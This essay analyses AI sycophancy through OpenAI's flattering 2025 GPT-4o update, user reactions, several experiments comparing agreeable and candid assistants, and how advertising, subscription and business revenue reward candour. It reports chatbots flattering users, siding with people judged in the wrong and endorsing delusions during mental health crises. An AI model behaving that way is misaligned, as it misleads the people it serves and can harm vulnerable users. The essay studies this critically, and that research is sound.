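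OpenAI also reconsidered what it was measuring. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. But OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That sign can mislead, because HH had done well on daily returns.

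The safer model soon came under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The memo didn't call for more flattery, but that target gave the team a reason to want a model that people enjoy.

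OpenAI's main response was to let users pick a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later to let them adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm separately. This is sensible because people want different things, provided that the settings change only the tone of an answer. A friendly assistant can still say that a business plan will fail. If the friendly setting made ChatGPT less likely to say so, users who chose it for the tone would lose accuracy without knowing it. OpenAI could check this by asking the same factual questions under every setting and comparing the answers.

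In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change is meant to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new rules, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

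The revised Spec also criticises models that optimise for immediate approval, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should consider how the user would react if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again. For example, someone who wants help with an angry email might later regret sending it. The model can point this out, but it should leave the decision to the user and not act on its own guess about what they would eventually prefer.

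KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style, which is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. So the model has to learn a user's tastes and adapt its tone to them without letting them affect its verdicts. This is difficult, and memory was one of the suspected causes of the flattery in April 2025.

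The new text may matter less than how OpenAI enforces it. Mowshowitz considers the revised Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and the old one did not prevent the April update. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

### Do users punish flattery?

Users objected to HH's flattery and the company withdrew the update within days, which offers some hope that competition will keep assistants honest. Users also kept watching for flattery afterwards. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

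Users spotted flattery in stock openings such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect". They also compared ChatGPT's answers with those of rival assistants and tested whether it would flatter them. One person who relied on it for a start-up proposed deliberately weak ideas, and it supported them all. That person then changed the settings so that it would challenge faulty reasoning. They also reported switching to Grok, a competitor, which had impressed them by calling an offensive joke rude.

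OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT that brought people back most often, over the objections of its staff. Many users suspected that the company had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged and subscribing, although Noshin and colleagues do not say how many. The evidence does not show this, since neither OpenAI nor the employees who spoke to the New York Times described a decision to make ChatGPT flatter people. But a business that selects products by how often people return can end up selling flattery without intending to.

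About 9.5% of the discussion in the forum expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some people valued the validation during a mental health crisis or after a trauma. These percentages are rough estimates based on lists of emotional words, and they cover only people who were already discussing the subject, so they can't show what the average user wants. About 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. This is better evidence of demand than complaints are, because writing and testing such instructions takes effort.

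People in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within two days. One likely reason is that the test measured an average, while a minority of users is enough to cause a backlash. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had objected strongly, that would have been half a million people, enough to fill social media with complaints but too small a share to show up in a small test. Also, people in the test mostly saw their own conversations, whereas the public saw screenshots of ChatGPT praising everyone, and people value a compliment less when they learn that ideas like the soggy cereal café got one too.

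The backlash also did little to reduce milder flattery. OpenAI returned to a version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default for another three months. During 2025, some people spent many hours a day with a chatbot that endorsed their delusions. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some of the cases led to lawsuits. These users kept coming back, so a measure of return visits would have counted them as successes.

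Users do seem to punish flattery when it is blatant enough to notice, but they can still favour a subtler kind in the short term. How much they favour it is uncertain because HH differed from its predecessor in several ways. People may have returned more often because it remembered them better or knew about more recent events. Experiments that change only how agreeable an assistant is can rule out such explanations, but they rarely last long enough to show whether people would tire of the flattery. OpenAI also withdrew HH too soon to find out.

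## Experiments comparing agreeable and accurate AI assistants

In several experiments, researchers have varied how much the same AI model sides with the user and recorded which version people like better. People usually prefer the more agreeable assistant, but in one large experiment they slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The result depends heavily on which alternative the researchers offered, because an ordinary chatbot already agrees with its users a good deal.

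*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports that respondents to Coelho and Hale's international survey on what people expect from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The experiments show how far this stated preference holds when people talk to an assistant that might contradict them.

### Agreement against disapproval

Myra Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and report that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do "49% more often than humans".

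The published 49% is really a difference in percentage points. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. A 49% increase would put the models at 58%, but a table in the 2025 preprint lists rates between 77% and 94%. Their average is about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these, compared with 0% for the forum. The published figure is probably an average of the two gaps, 48 and 51 points.

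Most answers took no clear position, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison. When these answers are included, GPT-5 endorsed the user in 39% of cases and objected in 4%, while human advisers endorsed in 12% and objected in 19%. Two of the smaller models endorsed users about as rarely as people did, but scored as sycophantic because they hardly ever objected. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, so they may be blunter than a friend's advice.

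The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher they rated the assistant that took their side. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7, and the others run from 1 to 7.

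| Experiment | Participants | Quality | Would use again | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

These differences are clear but modest. In the live chat, the 0.61-point difference was a 13% increase, which implies that the critical chatbot scored about 4.7 out of 7, so people were still fairly willing to return to an assistant that had told them they were wrong throughout a conversation.

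On a seven-point scale, the agreeable chatbot also left people about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a defence. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who believed it came from AI, but it swayed both groups about equally.

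In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore did not compare an agreeable assistant with an accurate one. The researchers also gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users nearly as often as the agreeable chatbot, so participants were in effect choosing between something like ordinary ChatGPT and a constant critic. The imagined conflicts come closer to testing accuracy, because the critical reply matched the verdict most outsiders had reached. None of the experiments had a neutral assistant; the team had found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

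Participants didn't seem to notice the agreeable chatbot's bias in their favor. When they wrote about their impressions of the live chat, 7% of those who used the agreeable chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical one.

### A choice of three assistants

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants. One assistant supported their view, another set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a third questioned their reasoning. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive one, and roughly 20% to 25% chose each of the other two.

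People who chose the supportive assistant tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Nearly half of the participants turned down the supportive assistant, some for reasons close to wanting accuracy. A company could find plenty of customers for a more candid product even if most people preferred a supportive one.

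This choice does not match well with what people say they want from AI. In another of the studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both, but cared much less about getting understanding and validation from AI. Another 391 people talked to either a supportive or a neutral assistant. They rated the supportive one higher for understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (0.73), the things people in the earlier study wanted mainly from friends and family, but no higher for information.

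Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether they would tire of constant support. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics where encouragement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Users of the supportive assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

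About 16% of participants with an assistant missed at least one conversation, and the rate did not differ clearly between the three assistants. This is only weak evidence that people tolerate being challenged, because anyone who completed all 12 conversations earned a $10 bonus.

To make the neutral assistant in these studies, the researchers had a second AI model remove any validating language from the answers. The results show that people prefer a supportive assistant to one edited in this way. The studies did not include an ordinary chatbot, so they do not show whether people would prefer the supportive assistant to the ChatGPT they already use.

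### More agreeable than an ordinary chatbot

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann made that kind of comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included forecasting the stock market, estimating a tax bill and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. Half of the chatbots behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. The other half had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

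The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share was 77%.

To see whether the chatbots pushed people further in the direction they were leaning, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choice of people who first leaned towards a higher answer, H, with that of people who leaned towards a lower one, L. Without a chatbot, the gap H − L was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered H by 0.113 and raised L by 0.103, so the gap changed by

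−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

The chatbot therefore moved people away from their initial leanings and closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which could be chance. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of an assistant like ChatGPT, assuming it was sycophantic, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

A one-sided chatbot can have this effect because more than a third of its arguments still favour the other side. Someone leaning towards an option has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so the reasons against it are more likely to be new to them. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, reducing the average error by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

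The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, although the difference was not always statistically clear. But it made people more certain of their answers, so customers who judged an assistant by how confident they felt afterwards would have picked the worse one.

Participants did not choose their chatbot, but after each conversation they rated it and said whether they would like the same one for a later task. The table shows the effects of the extra instruction and of using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o. The researchers assigned the model at random.

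| | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points (could be chance) | +5.3 points |

Extra sycophancy had tiny effects, and the experiment was large enough that a noticeable preference for it is very unlikely. Having the newer model mattered to people roughly three times as much. They preferred it without knowing which model they were using, even though some ChatGPT users had campaigned to keep the older one, GPT-4o.

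The question about the same chatbot was a real choice, but the answer counted for only 1% of participants and affected one conversation of a few minutes, so participants had little reason to think hard about it.

Before each conversation, participants also said whether they would rather use a chatbot for that task or save it for a later one, which gives a better idea of what people want from AI. They were more likely to want it for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral ones. They also tended to want it for the tasks where they later found it most useful. These choices suggest that people want help getting things right, at least with something like a tax bill.

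### Fifty-four other models

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies are making their models more sycophantic. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

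The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but this could be chance. Even if the rise is real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more agreeable chatbot, which did not push people further in the direction they were leaning.

This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a question about an economic decision. It can't detect flattery that builds up over a long emotional conversation, or a flattering model version that lasted only days, like the ChatGPT update of April 2025. The researchers also gave every model general instructions that they wrote, so the models may have behaved differently from the products people use. Within these limits, the comparison shows no sign that companies are competing to be the most agreeable.

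### An assistant told to be objective

Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less agreeable than the ordinary one, so their experiment can't show whether people would have liked it even more. Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain tested one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, which compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. They gave the ordinary version no special instructions. They told a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and raise doubts gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to put agreement ahead of the facts.

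Naveed and Fain first ran automated tests. On one set of questions, the objective version agreed with the user's stated opinion 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Another test measured how often the model's final answer was still correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. The table gives the ratings relative to the ordinary version, on five-point scales.

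| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

People found the objective version clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and they trusted it about half a point less. The two sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one, and the small differences among these three could easily be chance.

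Naveed and Fain point out that these results don't show that people chose the less accurate assistant. The participants never saw the test in the second column. They discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. These questions have no agreed answer, so the objective version couldn't regain the approval it lost by disagreeing by showing that it was more accurate.

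The accuracy test also slightly favors the objective version, because the simulated user was always wrong. An assistant that never changed its answer would do well on the test but would exasperate users who had spotted a real mistake. On ordinary exam questions, where nobody argued with the model, all four versions got 53% to 54% right. The objective version was no more knowledgeable than the others, but it was less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user disagreed.

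In the policy discussions, people changed their stated opinion about 37% of the time with either version of the assistant. They became less confident after 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one. Because the questions had no right answers, there is no way to tell whether becoming less confident was an improvement.

A second study was better suited to detecting a benefit. It asked 198 people to write two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and to revise them after feedback from one of the versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those who used the ordinary version. But an AI grader that did not know who had written the emails rated the final drafts equally good. Simple emails may leave little room for improvement. At least in these tasks, users had no practical reason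 to put up with an assistant they found less pleasant.

### Tone and content

The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but people rated it as less respectful. They may have found disagreement itself disrespectful, or the model may have expressed it coldly. Naveed and Fain could not separate these explanations because their instructions changed both what the assistant said and how it said it.

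Cheng's team separated agreement from tone in the experiment with 804 people. Each reply either defended or criticised the participant, in either a machine-like tone or the warm tone of a close friend. Readers can calculate from the preprint's figures how much higher people rated the agreeing reply in each tone.

| Advantage of the agreeing reply | Machine-like tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Would use again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
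| Quality | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

When both replies were warm, the supportive one lost most of its advantage over the critical one. People who read a warm critical reply were about as willing to make amends as those who read a cold one. In the formula for what a buyer will pay, warmth seems to reduce c, the discomfort of being corrected, without reducing the benefit of the correction.

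This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell an accurate assistant, but the evidence is thin. Only the result for integrity remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Participants also read just one message about an imagined conflict. Someone in a real quarrel might find a friendly reprimand more annoying than a plain one.

Other studies suggest that content matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three assistants identical instructions on tone, and participants still preferred the supportive one, although removing validating phrases from the neutral assistant probably made it sound less warm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that in Sun and Wang's experiment on attitudes to self-driving cars, an assistant gained trust by agreeing without flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of a chatbot's arguments predicted its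 effect on decisions better than its flattery did.

Developers may also struggle to make a model warm without making it agreeable, even if users would accept a kind assistant that tells them they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work by three members of their team, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### A preferred level of agreement

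The studies compared different parts of the range between harsh criticism and constant praise.

| Study | Less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot | Similar to an ordinary chatbot | More agreeable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* (live chat) | Critical | Agreeable | None | Agreeable preferred |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging | None | Supportive (not compared with an ordinary chatbot) | Supportive preferred by a majority |
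| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | None | Ordinary | More sycophantic | Ordinary slightly preferred |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Objective | Ordinary | Two sycophantic versions | Objective liked least, others about equal |

These results are compatible if people have a preferred level of agreement and dislike departures from it in either direction. Let s be how agreeable an assistant is, s* the level a user likes best, and k how much the user minds a departure from it. The user's satisfaction is then

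V − k(s − s*)²,

where V is their satisfaction with an ideal assistant. Between two assistants, the user prefers the more agreeable one whenever the midpoint between them is below s*. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a harsh critic scores 0, an ordinary chatbot 6 and a flatterer 9, and that s* is also 6. Users will prefer the chatbot to the critic, because the midpoint is 3, which makes them look as if they want agreement. They will also prefer the chatbot to the flatterer, because that midpoint is 7.5, and now they look as if they want candour. Their tastes are the same in both cases.

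The data from Naveed and Fain fit this only roughly. Satisfaction was much lower when the assistant agreed less than the ordinary version did, but barely changed when it agreed more, which looks more like a plateau than a peak. But with about 50 people per version, their study was far too small to detect a decline as slight as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. A parabola through the satisfaction ratings of the objective, ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions peaks at 78% agreement with the user's opinions, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary version. Moving from the ordinary version to that peak would raise satisfaction by only 0.05 points. Three points can't establish the shape of a curve, but these data give no reason to think that a company would gain much by making its assistant more agreeable.

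Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have adjusted their models to match people's favourite level of sycophancy, which would explain why that level is so close to what companies already supply. This is plausible, because companies train models on users' ratings and test new versions on users before releasing them. If so, today's sycophancy is the result of user demand, even though users don't want more of it.

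Habit is another possible explanation. People who use ChatGPT every day may judge other assistants by how much they resemble it. If so, users would adjust to an assistant that gradually became more candid, but if their taste is fixed, the company making that change would lose customers to its rivals. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with people who have rarely used a chatbot, or by slowly changing an assistant's candour over several months.

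People must also differ in how much agreement they want. In the experiment with three assistants, nearly half of the participants preferred one that did not take their side. The topic probably matters too. People may want sympathy after an argument with a sister and plain correction on a tax return, and the studies that found the strongest preference for agreement were about personal problems. An assistant that responds to everyone in the same way is a compromise between these preferences.

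The studies also seem to disagree about whether sycophancy harms people's judgement. Cheng's team found that agreeable replies made people more sure they were right, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less attached to their initial views. But Cheng's team had no group that went without advice, so their experiments can't show whether the agreeable assistant made people more sure or the critical one made them less sure. Comparing only Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots might also suggest that sycophancy polarises people, because the more sycophantic one widened the gap between the two groups by 0.18 standard deviations. But even the people who used that chatbot ended up about where those without a chatbot did.

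Rathje and colleagues' 2025 experiments on four divisive political issues fit this pattern. According to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, standard models did not affect people's attitudes, but models explicitly told to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

### Prices, time and feedback

Participants in these experiments earned money for taking part and didn't have to pay for an assistant, so giving a higher rating cost them nothing. The difference between a rating of 3.8 and one of 4.4 might lead people to cancel a $20 subscription, or it might not matter to them. The researchers could have tested this by having people bid for access to the assistants, as other teams have done with AI tools and newspaper subscriptions.

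Participants also rated the assistants before they could learn which one had been right, much as ChatGPT's users do when they press thumbs-up. These experiments should therefore underestimate demand for accuracy in work such as programming, where people soon discover mistakes. Their estimates are probably better for personal advice, because someone whose assistant encourages them to end a friendship may never find out whether that was a mistake.

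A better test would give people two assistants with the same warm tone, one of which agrees more and is wrong more often. They would use both for decisions with real stakes, such as purchases, forecasts or work tasks, and would learn the results. They would then bid for another month with the one they preferred. If people shifted their bids to the accurate assistant as the results came in, the main obstacle would be that users can't see accuracy. If they kept bidding for the agreeable one, they would be paying for agreement even though they knew it was wrong more often.

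If one assistant was right 70% of the time and the other 60%, a user making one decision a day would need more than three months to tell which was more accurate. The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks and gave each person 12 conversations.

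## How AI companies earn money and what it rewards

Nobody in those experiments had to pay for an assistant. AI companies learn what people want partly from their own revenue, and different customers reward different behaviour. A person who enjoys agreement may chat for longer and see more advertisements, while an employer whose staff act on wrong answers may cancel its contract.

### Where the money comes from

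OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Businesses supplied more than half of it, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Business revenue doubled in the quarter, according to the headline of 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). If both statements about business revenue are right, businesses account for at least $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

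Most of the rest comes from ChatGPT subscribers, and we can roughly estimate their number from these figures. Subtracting the businesses' half and perhaps $0.3 billion of advertising leaves at most $4.7 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion a month. If subscribers pay an average of $20 a month, there are almost 80 million of them, about 8% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The share is about 10% if the average is $15 because many people choose the cheap Go plan, and about 5% if it is $30 because some buy the most expensive plan. In each case, about 90% or more of users pay nothing.

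Anthropic depends much more on businesses. In the first half of 2026 it earned $13.06 billion, or 80% of its revenue, from customers who pay by usage, and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. These figures are from its stock-market filing, as described in 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. Some of the subscriptions are company plans, so individual subscribers must contribute less than 20% of revenue. Anthropic sells no advertising and the filing shows no plan to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

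Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was well above OpenAI's, but the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

Google's income from its assistant, Gemini, is harder to isolate because it is spread across search advertising, cloud contracts and subscriptions that also include storage. Advertising still brings in most of the parent company's revenue. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, sells subscriptions to its assistant, Grok, and charges developers to use it. The same group includes the social network X, which sells advertising.

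### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that they appear mainly to people on the free and Go plans, who make up the great majority of users. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, that they do not affect ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

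*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user is trying to do from several turns of conversation, and how an auction among advertisers then helps decide what to show. Someone who asks about draughty windows and then about the cost of new ones might see an advertisement for a glazing company.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August it was earning $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, measured as an annual rate. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The last figure may be a seasonal peak. Some of the spending may also be experimental,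 since advertising agencies were complaining in late August that the ads did not perform, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in November. At the pre-holiday rate, advertising earned about $2 a year for each weekly user, while a $20-a-month subscriber brings in $240. Persuading one more user in 120 to subscribe would earn as much as all the advertising.

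OpenAI still has reasons to want more advertising revenue. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its overall annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Advertising was one part of the business still growing fast.

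### What candour does to each kind of income

Advertising revenue depends on how much people use an assistant and how often they discuss something they could buy. Making the assistant more accurate but less agreeable could reduce both. People may chat less if they find it less pleasant, and it may talk them out of purchases. For example, someone planning a $40,000 kitchen becomes less valuable to advertisers if the assistant points out that they can't afford it. Advertising therefore rewards an assistant that keeps people interested in buying, even if it never flatters anyone. Accuracy also has some value to advertisers, because people who regret buying a vacuum cleaner on an assistant's advice may not ask it about the next one.

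Subscriptions give a company less reason to prolong conversations, since the fee stays the same and every extra answer uses computing power. Subscription income depends on whether people sign up and renew. Many sign up after trying the free version, when they know how pleasant the assistant is but have had little chance to learn how often it is right. Candour therefore probably loses the company some sign-ups. By the time they renew, subscribers may have noticed a few of the assistant's mistakes or been glad of a correction. Renewal is usually automatic, so mild irritation may lead to few cancellations. But a sharper change of manner can make subscribers threaten to leave, as the protests over GPT-4o show.

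Business customers have a stronger interest in accuracy, since they bear the cost of their staff's mistakes. Each contract is also worth far more than one person's subscription. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). They averaged about $1.7 billion each, as much as nine million people would pay over the same period at $20 a month. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over a year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Customers of that size can afford to test rival assistants on their own work. But if they choose by asking employees which assistant they like, agreeableness will still affect the choice.

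Customers who pay per use often pay for failed attempts too. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 85% of attempts, and the customer pays for each attempt until one works. The average task then takes 1/0.85 = 1.18 attempts. If the success rate rises to 90%, the average falls to 1.11 and the bill for the same work falls by about 6%. The company earns more only if customers respond by giving the assistant more than about 6% more tasks.

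Customers' use has grown far faster than that. According to 极客公园, Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers spend about nine times what they did a year earlier. The figure excludes individual subscribers, and much of the growth must come from new uses rather than greater accuracy. But when spending grows this fast, a company loses very little revenue if its AI makes fewer mistakes that it could have charged for.

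Poor quality hurts a company sooner when its customers can leave easily. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) contrasts consumers, who stay out of habit, with businesses, which stay because of contracts. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". A customer that pays per use may be able to switch to a rival the next day without cancelling anything.

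Events in 2026 suggest that such shifts happen. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. OpenAI had also cut its prices. Business income therefore seems to respond to quality within months, but accuracy is only one part of quality.

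### The same change in two companies

In this invented example, two companies each earn $1 billion a year, and both make their assistants more accurate and less agreeable. Users spend 10% less time with the new version, which cuts advertising income by 10%. Slightly more subscribers leave than join, which cuts subscription income by 1%. Business customers are happier, so the share of business income lost to cancelled contracts falls from 10% to 7%.

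| Source | Business-led company | Change | Advertising-led company | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $50m | −$5m | $500m | −$50m |
| Subscriptions | $450m | −$4.5m | $300m | −$3m |
| Businesses | $500m | +$15m | $200m | +$6m |
| Total | $1,000m | +$5.5m | $1,000m | −$47m |

The business-led company, whose income mix is roughly like OpenAI's, gains from candour, and the advertising-led company loses. But the business-led company might also reject the change. In a four-week A/B test, it would see its advertising and subscription income fall by about $0.7 million, while few annual contracts would have come up for renewal. Managers who relied on the test would give up a larger gain that arrived later.

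### Do business customers protect everyone else?

Companies often train one large model and adapt it for different customers, so businesses help pay for the knowledge and skill that free users get. Anthropic organises its research priorities and product plans around business use, according to 极客公园. It books the cost of free access as sales and marketing, because programmers who like Claude often persuade their employers to buy it. That gives the company a reason to make the free version impressive at work as well as pleasant to talk to.

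But a company can change how candid a model is without changing what it knows, as Naveed and Fain did with instructions alone. Producing the knowledge in a shared model is expensive, but adjusting the model's willingness to contradict users costs almost nothing, so a company could sell a blunt version to banks and a soothing one to the public. OpenAI already lets users pick a personality, and the GPT-4o it sold to developers differed from the one in ChatGPT.

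Two things limit how much the consumer and business versions can differ. More than 60% of Americans who use AI say they use it for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, so many can compare the assistant they use at home with the one at the office. A scandal about flattery in the consumer product may also worry the managers who sign business contracts. Neither would do much to reduce mild flattery in conversations about someone's marriage, which an employer never sees.

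Companies may also hold back for reasons other than income. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. That duty lets managers accept a loss for the sake of candour, but they must decide how large a loss is worthwhile.

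### Does "truth-seeking" sell?

Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" assistant. If people want accuracy and believe the claim, Grok should attract paying customers. One example of its appeal is the Reddit user who switched to Grok after ChatGPT criticised an offensive joke.

Even an exact count of Grok's paying users would not show how many were paying for the truth. Many get Grok as part of a paid X account, along with benefits such as greater visibility for their posts, and some may like its humour or its owner.

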